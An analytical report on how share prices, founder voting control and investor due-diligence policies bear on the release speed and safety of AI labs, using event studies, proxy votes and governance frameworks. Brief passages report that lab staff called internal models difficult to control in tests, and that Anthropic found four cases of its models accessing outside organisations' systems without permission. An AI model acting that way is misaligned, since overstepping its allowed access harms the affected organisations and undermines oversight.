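OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In December, Grant and Metz of the New York Times, who had obtained a memo and an audio recording, reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected numerous groups to respond to the threat. Someone in Google's management reportedly declared a "code red". Pichai later said the phrase was not his but did not deny that it had happened, according to Fortune (2023). Google also asked its co-founders for help, as Tabahriti reported in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*.

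Google also had a commercial reason to hesitate. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who runs an AI start-up, told Grant and Metz that people who get a perfect answer from a chatbot won't click on any advertisements. Google's parent company, Alphabet (2023), reported on 2 February that search and related advertising brought in $42.6 billion of its $76 billion in quarterly revenue.

Pichai told investors on that day's earnings call that Google would make its language models available "in the coming weeks and months". He promised to proceed "boldly, but with a deep sense of responsibility". Alphabet was cutting jobs, its operating income had fallen 17% from a year earlier, and its shares had lost 40% of their value in 2022. Pichai therefore had reason to reassure shareholders as well as to compete with OpenAI.

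Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on Monday 6 February. On Tuesday, Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT functions, which it had already released to the public. Just before Google's own event in Paris on Wednesday, Reuters pointed out a mistake in an advertisement for Bard. In response to a question about the James Webb Space Telescope, Bard suggested that the telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had done so in 2004.

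Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value, according to Coulter and Bensinger in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told them that Google seemed to have "fallen asleep" on adding AI to search, and that its scramble to catch up had led to a rushed announcement. A Google spokesperson said the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, and that a programme for outside testers would start that week. But a CNBC report in the AI Incident Database shows that Google had already announced those testers that Monday, so the programme was not a response to the fall in share price.

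Google had further trouble in 2024 with wrong answers in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of failures in products that use language models, lists AI Overviews among the cases with severe consequences for the company responsible. The review's examples of severe consequences include bad publicity in major international media and an urgent change to the product, as well as a large fall in share price, so the listing doesn't establish that investors reacted.

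### How unusual was the fall?

Economists use event studies to estimate how much of a share's movement is due to a particular piece of news. They first work out how the share would normally have moved, given what the market did that day. The difference between this and the actual movement is the abnormal return:

Abnormal return = R − (α + βRₘ)

R is the share's return and Rₘ is the market's. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. If β is 1.2, a 1% fall in the market predicts a 1.2% fall in the share. α is the share's average daily return after removing the market's effect, and is usually close to zero. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) estimates both from about a year of daily returns, ending two days before the event. For events that unfold over several days, researchers add up the daily abnormal returns to get a cumulative abnormal return.

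On the day of the Paris event, Alphabet's Class A shares closed at $99.37, down 7.68%, according to Coinspeaker's *Alphabet (GOOGL) Shares Slide 7% as Analysts Disapprove of Google AI Event*. That is a loss of about $8.27 a share. Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2023) lists 12.8 billion shares in three classes, so its market value fell by about $106 billion if all three fell equally. Valetkevitch (2023) reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.11% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.68%. In the table, α is zero and β varies.

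| Market index | Assumed β | Predicted return | Abnormal return | Abnormal loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | 1.0 | −1.11% | −6.57% | $91bn |
| S&P 500 | 1.2 | −1.33% | −6.35% | $88bn |
| Nasdaq Composite | 1.0 | −1.68% | −6.00% | $83bn |

The market's fall explains only $15 billion to $23 billion of Alphabet's loss under these assumptions. A full study would also compare the abnormal return with the share's usual variation. If the standard deviation of Alphabet's daily abnormal returns was 2%, for example, a 6% fall would be three standard deviations and unlikely to happen by chance.

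The indexes are imperfect comparisons because Alphabet belongs to both and pulled them down more than any other company did. Microsoft, which is also in both, rose about 3%, possibly because investors expected it to take business from Google. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that such effects on other companies can make an event study overstate or understate the impact of news.

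The calculation also can't separate the effect of the mistake from that of other news about Google. CNBC reported that Alphabet's shares slid during the Paris event, which suggested that investors had hoped for a stronger response to Microsoft. Google's managers had a financial reason to test products more carefully if the mistake caused the fall, but to launch them faster if disappointment with the event caused it. The $100 billion loss is therefore poor evidence either that shareholders punish carelessness or that they demand speed.

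### Shareholders or competitors?

The fall in Alphabet's share price in February cannot have caused Google's rush, because Pichai had redirected staff in December and Google had announced Bard two days before the fall. The decline in the shares during 2022 might have contributed. But Page and Brin held about half the votes, so other shareholders could not realistically outvote them, and both founders were helping with the response to ChatGPT.

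The founders controlled Alphabet, but they could still face financial pressure because much of their own wealth was in its shares. Losing search customers to Microsoft would hurt Alphabet's revenue and share price, so competitors and shareholders would often push managers in the same direction. Awadallah's point about advertising suggests that these pressures could also conflict. Shareholders who cared mainly about the next year's profits might have wanted Google to delay its chatbot, while competition made a delay dangerous. Google's decision to launch fits competitive pressure better than pressure for short-term profits, though shareholders with a longer view might also have supported it.

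Insiders' statements at the time mostly suggest that Google was reacting to competitors. The memo and recording that Grant and Metz obtained concerned the threat from ChatGPT. On the earnings call, Pichai said Google had been preparing for this moment since early 2022, well before ChatGPT came out. However, a chief executive speaking to shareholders has an obvious reason to deny that a competitor caught the company unprepared.

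Fortune noted in April 2023 that Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Microsoft's Bing as the default search engine on its phones, which put at risk a Google contract worth $3 billion a year. Google's managers could worry about losing that contract even if no shareholder raised the matter.

OpenAI later reacted to Google in much the same way. Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that Altman had raised his own alarm about Google's AI model. OpenAI had no listed shares, so a falling share price could not have prompted him. It did need money from private investors, but the similarity suggests that a strong competitor can cause this kind of alarm without pressure from the stock market.

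Share prices can't show whether pressure from investors or competition with Microsoft mattered more to Google's managers. An early launch made for either reason could come with the same announcement and move the share price in the same way.

### Studies of launches and incidents

Few frontier labs have listed shares, so researchers often look at how AI news affects other companies' share prices. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measures how closely companies' share prices moved with growth in the use of AI models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 models. It compares the fifth of companies with the strongest positive link to AI use with the fifth at the other extreme.

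Borri and colleagues studied 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. From the release day to five trading days later, the companies with the strongest positive link returned 1.7% more. The difference fell to 0.9% after they adjusted for factors that commonly affect returns, and was then significant only at the 10% level. The response to 36 releases by other developers was weaker.

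Some of the 1.7% would probably have happened anyway, because the same group of companies did 0.34% better in weeks without a major release. The gap also began to open before the releases, perhaps because investors expected them. These results suggest that investors think better models help some companies more than others. Borri and colleagues did not compare rushed releases with careful ones, so the results do not show whether investors prefer a lab to launch early. The companies were also not mainly AI developers. The S&P 500 company with the strongest positive link was AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise.

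New AI abilities can also hurt companies that sell competing services. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined news about AI agents in early 2026, including an announcement by Anthropic. Around one event in February, share prices fell most at companies whose revenue the technology threatened most directly. Trading in service vendors' shares roughly doubled, but it rose almost as much in the comparison group, so heavy trading alone did not show that investors expected harm. The paper describes these results as exploratory.

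Investors don't always welcome a company's plans for AI either. In *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck studied 526 announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024. The average return over three days was −0.176%, a loss of about €18 million for a company worth €10 billion.

The evidence on AI accidents is much weaker. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found an average abnormal loss of 21.04% at five American financial companies. With such a small sample, a disaster at one company could account for much of the average, even if AI played a minor part in it. Across the financial industry, the study found a loss of only 0.13% over three days. Neither figure is a good guide to how an accident would affect a frontier lab.

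*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) covers a larger collection of 1,901 incidents, but it studies company disclosures rather than share prices. For example, it checks whether a company's filings up to 90 days after an incident is recorded mention a resulting lawsuit, recall or change of policy. Researchers could use those filings to find incidents serious enough to affect investors, although companies might leave out some they had kept quiet.

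Delays are particularly hard to study because a lab can postpone a model without telling anyone. OpenAI publicly held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). But OpenAI's shares were not listed, and Microsoft's share price is a poor substitute because its stake in OpenAI is only one part of a much larger business.

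### When AI leaders called for a slowdown

Investors had a clearer chance to react to caution on Monday 14 September 2026, because Amodei had called for slower AI development over the weekend and Altman had supported him. Nvidia, whose chips most labs depend on, fell 3.4% that day, while the S&P 500 fell 0.5%, according to the Associated Press' *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026).

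Shares in some companies that develop AI rose. By late morning Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while the chipmakers AMD, Intel and Marvell were down 5% to 6% (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*). Luria, the analyst who had criticised Google's Bard launch, explained that large technology companies could stop building data centres and profit from those they already had. Another analyst, Dan Ives, suggested that Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

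Both explanations weaken the claim that shareholders always want faster development. Alphabet's shareholders might earn more if the whole industry slowed and spent less on chips, although Nvidia's would probably earn less. An investor who owned the whole S&P 500 lost only 0.5% that day, and more companies in the index rose than fell. This fits the theoretical argument that diversified investors have less to lose from a slowdown than investors in one company.

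There was other bad news that Monday. Oil prices rose, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reported that traders saw an 88% chance of an interest rate increase that week. Worries that AI shares were too expensive had also been growing for some time.

Investors may also have doubted that a slowdown would happen. Luria noted that the labs had not announced a halt to training. If investors saw a one-in-ten chance of a slowdown, and this explained all of Nvidia's 3.4% fall, a certain slowdown would have reduced the company's value by about a third. The probability investors assigned is unknown, so the small movement in September could be consistent with a slowdown having a very large effect on share prices.

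Share prices mostly reflect expected profits, so even a precise estimate of that effect would not show what investors wanted. A fund manager who hoped for a slowdown might still sell Nvidia shares, expecting it to reduce chip sales. Someone who thought Amodei was wrong might buy Alphabet shares for the reason Luria gave. People who trade large amounts also influence the price more.

Nvidia fell much further on 4 December, by nearly 8%. According to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026), the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets. There was also a report that day that Nvidia might file its quarterly accounts late, which could worry shareholders regardless of what happened at OpenAI. The fall therefore doesn't show that investors care more about a lab's revenue than about its safety.

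### Anthropic's first four days of trading

Anthropic's listing put a market price on a company that is almost entirely a frontier lab. Its shares opened at $111.50 on Thursday 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the $83 IPO price, although the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Friday's closing price comes from Zinner, Tuesday's comes from Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026), and Monday's is an estimate from the reported size of Tuesday's fall.

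| Date | Closing price | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November | $97.17 | +17% from the $83 offer price |
| 20 November | $88.91 | −8.5% |
| 23 November | About $86 | About −3% |
| 24 November | $81.91 | About −5% |

On Tuesday 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two labs doubted whether their most powerful internal models could ever be released safely. More than two dozen sources told Axios that the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models internal or stop training new ones.

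Axios published the article at 10:45 UTC. At 12:13, Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares had fallen below the offer price before the market opened. They dropped as low as $75.61 during the day, then recovered more than half of the loss by the close.

The timing does not show that the article caused the fall. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) noted that the cause was not immediately clear. The shares had already fallen on both previous trading days, and Friday's drop was larger than Tuesday's at the close. Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026) reported that one analyst called the decline "the real price discovery", meaning that investors were still working out what the company was worth.

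An ordinary event study can't settle the question, because the method normally needs about a year of earlier returns and Anthropic had traded for only three days before the article. Researchers could assume a β based on similar companies, but they still wouldn't know how much Anthropic's shares usually move on a day without important news.

It is also unclear whether the article should have raised or lowered the price. Investors might have expected Anthropic to release fewer models and earn less, or feared an accident, but they might also have concluded that its technology was further ahead than they had thought. A fall in the price would favour caution if investors feared an accident, but speed if they feared delays.

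The article is better evidence about managers than the share price is. Employees with direct knowledge of the models told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. The employees were anonymous and were worried about future decisions, so their statements do not establish that any executive had already made that choice. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more work on security.

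## Voting records at Meta and Alphabet

Shareholder votes show what investors want more clearly than share sales do, because each vote is on a specific written proposal, while traders seldom reveal why they sold. American companies also have to publish the vote totals. Shareholders at Meta and Alphabet have voted on several proposals about AI, and every one put to a vote in 2025 and 2026 failed. The founders cast most of the votes at both companies, so the totals need adjusting to show what other shareholders wanted.

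### How ten-vote shares work

Meta and Alphabet sell Class A shares with one vote each to the public, while their founders keep Class B shares with ten votes each. Alphabet also issues Class C shares, which have no vote. If a founder owns a fraction x of a company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder holds 10x / (10x + 1 − x) of the votes. This is a majority when x exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%.

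The table draws on Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) and Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the documents that companies send to shareholders before a vote.

| | Meta | Alphabet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes per share | Class A: 1, Class B: 10 | Class A: 1, Class B: 10, Class C: 0 |
| Founders' share of all votes | Mark Zuckerberg, 60.8% | Larry Page, 27.4%, and Sergey Brin, 25.3% |
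| Founders' share of the company | 13.5% | About 12% together |
| Founders' share of votes cast in 2026 | 69% | 60% |

Alphabet's proxy statement leaves out non-voting shares, so the 12% is an estimate. Alphabet's *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026) shows Brin owned about 360 million Class C shares, roughly one for each of his Class B shares, which gives him 5.9% of the company. The estimate assumes Page holds Class C and Class B shares in the same ratio.

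Zuckerberg can defeat any proposal alone, but Page and Brin have a majority only when they vote together. If they disagreed, other shareholders could decide the result. The same could happen at Anthropic if its founders were deadlocked.

Selling new shares hardly weakens this control. When Alphabet (2026) did so, it told buyers that Class B would still carry 58.83% of the votes, down from about 58.9% in April. Alphabet also pays its staff in Class C shares, which carry no votes. Class B shares convert to Class A when their owner sells them, so the founders lose control mainly by selling or giving away their own stock.

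### Adjusting the reported vote

If a founder casts a fraction f of the votes and opposes a proposal, its support among everyone else is:

Support among other votes = reported support / (1 − f)

With f at 61%, other shareholders cast 39% of the votes, so a reported 15% means that about 38% of their votes were in favour (15 / 39). The proposal can't pass even if they all support it, because it would get only 39%.

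This version understates outside support because 61% is Zuckerberg's share of all eligible votes. Many other shareholders don't vote, so he cast about 69% of the votes at the May 2026 meeting. The divisor should therefore be about 0.31, and a reported 15% would mean support from 48% of the votes cast by other shareholders.

In 2026, the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, asked shareholders at both Meta and Alphabet to vote on a proposal requesting a yearly report on the risks of using outside data unethically or improperly to develop and run AI. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) provides its voting figures. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's official totals, provides those for Alphabet.

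| | Meta | Alphabet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes in favour | 504 million | 1,511 million |
| All votes cast, including abstentions | 4,969 million | 12,370 million |
| Reported support | 10.1% | 12.2% |
| Votes removed | 3,418 million (Zuckerberg) | 8,358 million (all Class B) |
| Votes remaining | 1,550 million | 4,013 million |
| Support among remaining votes | 32.5% | 37.6% |

The calculation assumes that Zuckerberg voted all his shares against the proposal. He almost certainly did, because Meta counted nearly every Class B share as present, and votes in favour and abstentions together came to only 522 million.

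The assumption is weaker for Alphabet, where people other than Page and Brin own about a tenth of the Class B shares. Removing only the two founders' votes gives support of about 31% instead of 37.6%. At both companies, the remaining votes include some executives' votes and exclude shareholders who didn't vote. The results therefore estimate support among other voters, not among all independent shareholders.

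### What shareholders asked for

Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian fund manager, asked Alphabet to commission an outside assessment of what more it could do about false information from its AI. Vancity cited a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which Google's Gemini spread false claims nearly 17% of the time. Alphabet replied that its testers had run more than 350 exercises in 2025 to find faults in its AI, and that it puts hidden watermarks in AI-generated content.

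The United Church of Canada's pension plan wanted Alphabet's audit committee to have formal responsibility for AI risks, including risks to human rights. It objected that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' written duties in October 2025. Alphabet answered that the whole board oversees AI and that a prescriptive rule was unnecessary.

Zevin Asset Management, on behalf of two shareholders, submitted the proposal most closely related to military use. Zevin asked whether gaps in Alphabet's policies could let governments use its cloud services for surveillance, censorship or targeting, and gave the example of Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. In its reply, Alphabet described its privacy programme and its procedures for resisting unlawful or excessive government requests for customers' data, but did not mention Nimbus.

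At Meta, the faith-based investor Mercy Investment Services and two co-filers asked for an assessment of how the company uses people's conversations with chatbots to personalise advertising. Meta said that it already explains this, and that it does not use conversations about subjects such as health or religion to choose advertisements.

NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan asked Meta and Alphabet to move to one vote per share, and suggested a seven-year transition. The Illinois state treasurer and a Schroders fund asked only that Meta publish its voting results separately for each class of share. According to an appeal to shareholders on ICCR's website, this would not change anyone's voting rights. Meta called the separate reporting unnecessary and said that few companies with several share classes do it.

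| Proposal in 2026 | Reported support | Estimated support among other votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Meta: one vote per share | 26.4% | 84.7% |
| Meta: results by share class | 20.1% | 64.4% |
| Alphabet: AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Meta: chatbot data and advertising | 6.6% | 21.1% |
| Alphabet: data privacy and government use | 6.0% | 18.5% |
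| Alphabet: AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |

Every AI proposal at these meetings would have failed even without the founders' votes, because most other voters also opposed the reports and committee duties that AI campaigners wanted. The founders did block changes to how the companies are governed. Some large funds might vote differently if their votes could decide the outcome, but the vote totals provide no evidence of this.

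Support has changed little from year to year. PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a page in an investor network's database, lists 12.37% support for the data proposal in 2025, and its *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* lists 9.93%. TechGraph's *Alphabet shareholders reject all 13 proposals, re-elect entire board* reports 3.83 billion votes for equal voting at Alphabet and 8.66 billion against in 2025, or about 31% support. At Meta, the equal-vote proposal's filers put outside support at 84% in 2024, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, and at 88% in 2025.

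Outside shareholders sometimes back safety proposals. Campaigners calculate that a 2024 proposal on child safety at Meta won 59.1% of the votes that management did not control. But a 2026 proposal asking for a report on tying executives' pay to child safety won only about 11% of votes other than Zuckerberg's. Shareholders may have shared the concern but rejected this particular remedy.

None of the 2026 proposals at either company called for delaying, restricting or further testing a frontier model before release. The votes therefore provide little evidence about whether shareholders would accept a costly delay.

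### What founders have done with their control

Meta's spending is the clearest case of a founder continuing despite the market's doubts. According to NorthStar's proposal, Meta lost $214 billion in market value in October 2025 after investors became alarmed about AI spending. At an ordinary company, a loss of that size might encourage an investor to campaign for new directors, but nobody could win such a campaign against Zuckerberg.

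Six months later, Meta (2026) reported that its quarterly costs had risen 35% from a year earlier, slightly faster than its revenue. Zuckerberg said the company was "on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people". At the annual meeting in May, he presented AI agents, AI hardware and better advertising as major opportunities, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* (2026).

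Other shareholders might not have stopped Zuckerberg. Without his own votes, he would still have won about 79% support for re-election as a director. Many shareholders evidently want equal votes but also want him to stay. John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, had much less support. About 55% of the votes other than Zuckerberg's were withheld from him, but he kept his seat on the board.

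The investors who sold Meta shares in October were worried about cost, not safety. If they had controlled the company, they might have slowed its AI development by cutting spending, but they might also have cut safety research, which brings in no revenue of its own.

Zuckerberg has also changed Meta's policy on open release, which means publishing a model so that others can run and modify it. Open release is an important safety decision because a developer can't recall a model after people have downloaded it. In July 2024, Zuckerberg argued that open AI models would be better for both Meta and the world. A year later, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Shareholders did not vote on either position. He may have become more cautious, but keeping a model private also makes it easier to charge for.

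Google's founders, Page and Brin, already controlled the company when it asked them to help it respond to ChatGPT. They had stopped running Alphabet in 2019, but the company says they "continue to deeply oversee" its strategy as directors. Brin returned to work on Google's AI models. In a February 2025 memo, he told staff that the final race to AGI had begun and recommended a 60-hour week. Alphabet's capital spending rose 74% that year to $91.4 billion, much of it for AI infrastructure. The founders' formal role is harder to see because the board's executive committee, which consists of Page, Brin and Pichai, did not meet in 2025.

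SpaceX has owned a frontier lab since it bought xAI, and its founder has even stronger control. Musk has about 82% of the votes. If everyone voted, a proposal he opposed could win at most 18%, and a reported 15% would mean that 83% of the other votes were in favour. Shareholders who invested because of SpaceX's rockets or satellites cannot vote separately on its AI business. Musk supported the call for slower AI development in September 2026. He would not need other shareholders' agreement to slow xAI down or to change his mind.

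### Does founder control favour caution?

Meta and Alphabet both defend unequal voting rights by saying these let managers think about the long term. This could help safety, because a founder who believed a model was dangerous could hold it back for a year and keep control of the board even if the share price fell.

But neither company's defence gives an example of this. Alphabet says its structure allows managers to "take calculated risks" and pursue large opportunities, including its work on AI. That is an argument for freedom from shareholders, and a founder can use that freedom to move faster as easily as to slow down.

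The record at Meta fits the less reassuring view better, since Zuckerberg used his votes to protect an expensive effort to build more powerful AI when investors objected. But control by outside shareholders would not necessarily have been safer, because most of their votes went against proposals for even modest reports on AI risks. As at Anthropic, much depends on how dangerous the founders believe AI is.

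### Have losing proposals changed anything?

A proposal can influence a company even if it fails, because managers may make a concession to avoid an embarrassing vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that the church pension plan's proposal on AI oversight may have influenced Alphabet before the vote, because the company had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and cited it when opposing the proposal.

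The proposal probably did not prompt the reorganisation. It criticises changes that Alphabet made to its committees' duties that October, so the pension plan must have written it afterwards. The new committee also lacked the formal duty the plan wanted, which was to oversee AI and its effects on human rights. Another possible reason for the reorganisation is a recent settlement, mentioned in the proposal, between Alphabet and shareholders who had sued over its governance.

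None of the AI proposals that lost these votes clearly changed either company's conduct. Voting records probably omit some successes, though, because investors often withdraw a proposal before the vote when a company agrees to part of it. Meta says that in its latest round of meetings it met more than 50 shareholders, who together owned about 40% of its shares, and that AI was one of the main topics. Funds may achieve more in such private conversations than at the annual meeting.

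Founder votes can also keep a proposal from returning. Under a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2020, a company may leave out a proposal if the last one on much the same subject won too little support. The required support rises with the number of votes on that subject in the past five years. The last column below uses Meta's 2026 turnout.

| Previous votes in five years | Reported support needed | Support needed among votes other than Zuckerberg's |
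| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 5% | 16% |
| Two | 15% | 48% |
| Three or more | 25% | 80% |

Alphabet could apparently exclude the data proposal in 2027 under the 2020 rule, because its shareholders have voted on it twice and it won only about 12% the second time. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* nevertheless predicts that the proposal will qualify again. Meta could also use the rule to exclude a proposal. The equal-vote proposal at Meta passed the highest threshold in 2026 by less than two percentage points, even though about 85% of the votes not cast by Zuckerberg supported it.

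## Investor policies on responsible AI: due diligence and stewardship

Shareholder proposals are the most public way for investors to raise concerns about AI, but much of the pressure is private. Some investors question a company before buying its shares (due diligence), and some use votes, meetings and public statements to change companies they already own shares in (stewardship). Many now have written policies for one or both. Most of these policies cover ordinary business uses of AI, such as customer service and hiring, and none is publicly known to have changed a frontier lab's decision about a release.

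### Commitments and questionnaires for venture funds

In November 2023, Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit that brings together investors and technology founders, published voluntary commitments on AI. Thirty-five investors signed them, according to Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023). InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023) reports that the commitments cover how start-ups should forecast risks and "audit and test to ensure product safety".

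The commitments were mainly for small companies. Lauren Wagner, an adviser to the nonprofit, said in Fortune's *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage responsible AI use* (2023) that large companies already had responsible AI teams and early-stage ones did not. But some signatories have links to frontier labs. An investment arm of SoftBank signed, though the reported conditions of SoftBank's later investment in OpenAI did not cover how the lab tests its models.

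Radical Ventures, a fund that invests only in AI, has published a framework based on its own due diligence. The Logic's *As AI funding booms, Radical Ventures launches new tool to help investors* notes that Radical did not propose a threshold for acceptable risk or tell other funds to avoid particular uses of AI. Two funds could therefore use the framework, find the same risk and make opposite decisions.

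Reframe Venture, a network that works with more than 500 venture funds, released the most recent due diligence tool for AI with two partners in late 2025. The network dropped its earlier name, VentureESG, because people's misunderstanding of ESG (environmental, social and governance issues) was limiting its opportunities, according to its *Reframing Venture Capital*. Investors can use the tool to look for blind spots in a start-up's governance and for heavy dependence on one supplier's model or data, according to Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025).

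Reframe Venture also published an introduction to AI, which it advertised as having "no superintelligence talk" (Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025)). Omitting that topic is reasonable for funds whose start-ups build products on other companies' models, since those start-ups have little control over the most dangerous capabilities. But it makes the introduction less useful to a fund deciding whether to invest in the lab that trains the model.

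### How many funds assess AI risk

Reframe Venture and its partners surveyed 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% expected companies with stronger responsible AI practices to do better financially. But only 14% rated their own firm's assessment of AI risk as good, and 27% thought they had enough expertise, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*. Fewer than half considered responsible AI in due diligence (UK Private Capital, *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture*, 2026).

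The 14% is about eight people, so even if the sample had been random, the true figure could be anywhere from about 5% to 23%. The organisers sent the survey to members of two networks for responsible and impact investing, so the sample was not random. Venture investors outside those networks probably assess AI risk less often.

The pension funds and other institutions that invest in venture funds may be able to change this. About half of the respondents expected responsible AI to come up when they next raised a fund. Until recently, these institutions had little formal leverage over the most famous firms. Pandian and Dunbar, writing around 2022 for the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network whose members promise to consider ESG issues, observed that virtually none of the best-known venture firms had joined.

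### Taking Anthropic through one framework

Alphinity, an Australian fund manager, and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, have published a more detailed method. They interviewed 28 listed companies for *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024). Of the companies they invited, 34% declined, which implies about 14 refusals. Among the 28 interviewed, 40% had an internal responsible AI policy but only 10% had published one.

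An investor using the framework first rates how risky a company's uses of AI are. The framework covers 27 uses in nine sectors and borrows its risk categories from the EU's AI Act. Credit scoring, for example, is high risk, while spam filtering is low risk. The framework is hard to apply to a company like Anthropic, whose customers can use the same model for both. It has no category for general-purpose models, so the investor would have to rate the many uses of Anthropic's models separately or treat the whole company as high risk.

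In the second step, the investor awards one point for each of ten signs of good governance. A score of 8 or more is strong, and 3 or less is weak. In the third step, the investor would normally put 42 more detailed questions to the company's experts. The table applies some of the published questions from both steps to Anthropic.

| Subject | What the investor would check | Public evidence | What the investor must take on trust |
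| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release decisions | Do sensitive uses need extra approval? | A published policy links safeguards to a model's capabilities; Anthropic refused some military uses | Who could stop a launch at the last minute |
| Testing | Do independent experts evaluate the models? | Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same access as employees | Whether executives would act on an evaluator's objection |
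| Incident reporting | Does the company track incidents and tell outsiders about serious ones? | Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models | Whether it has found all of them |
| Board oversight | Is a board committee responsible, and does the board get a report at least once a year? | The board has a safety and risk committee | What executives tell the committee |

A lab's yes to an investor's question can be misleading even when it is honest. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' tests after OpenAI disclosed its own incident in July 2026. Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which models had accessed real organisations' systems without permission. Before that search, Anthropic could honestly have told an investor that it tracked incidents, and the investor would have awarded the point even though Anthropic had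 not yet found these cases.

The scoring also gives every sign of good governance equal weight. A company that trained its employees and had a technology expert on its board, but did not track incidents, could still score 9 out of 10. None of the ten points depends on whether anyone can stop a release. A frontier lab could therefore get a strong score while leaving out the information that matters most for a dangerous model.

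Most of the example questions concern issues such as bias, privacy, complaints and energy use. None is about losing control of a model or about someone using it to cause mass deaths. The question about independent evaluation comes closest, because it mentions foundation models, the large general-purpose models that labs train. Alphinity and CSIRO also warn companies that too much caution could stifle innovation. They designed the framework for investors in every sector, so its focus on ordinary uses is understandable, but an investor in a lab would need to add their own questions.

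### What large shareholders expect

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, published its expectations on AI in August 2023. In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho write that boards are accountable for how their companies develop and use AI. They want companies to have their AI systems independently verified and regularly audited, and to put extra controls on systems that could do particularly severe harm.

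Those extra controls could apply to a frontier model, though Tangen and Smith Ihenacho do not specify what the controls should be. They also support comprehensive regulation and explain that a long-term, diversified investor would benefit from it. Economic theory predicts this for a universal owner.

The fund also encourages companies to adopt AI quickly. Its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, said that companies that ignored AI would "disqualify themselves as being complete morons", according to The Star's *Norway wealth fund to firms* (2023). The two positions are compatible, since a bank can use AI widely and test it carefully. But an executive who hears both may find it easier to show the fund a new AI product than one the company decided not to release.

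A year later, Carine Smith Ihenacho, the fund's governance chief, said boards still needed to learn much more about AI (Cyprus Mail, *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says*, 2024). A 1.5% shareholder can raise this with a board but cannot outvote the founders of Meta or Alphabet.

Many funds also take voting advice from specialist firms. One of these, ISS, generally assesses proposals on social issues case by case. Its smaller rival, Glass Lewis, said in its 2025 guidelines for US companies that it would generally not judge a board's oversight of AI unless there had been a serious incident. If poor oversight had materially harmed shareholders, Glass Lewis might recommend voting against the directors responsible. Waiting for an incident is a poor safeguard against an irreversible disaster, though it may work for a faulty chatbot, because the company can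 fix it and the board will be more careful next time.

### Results of the ethical AI coalition

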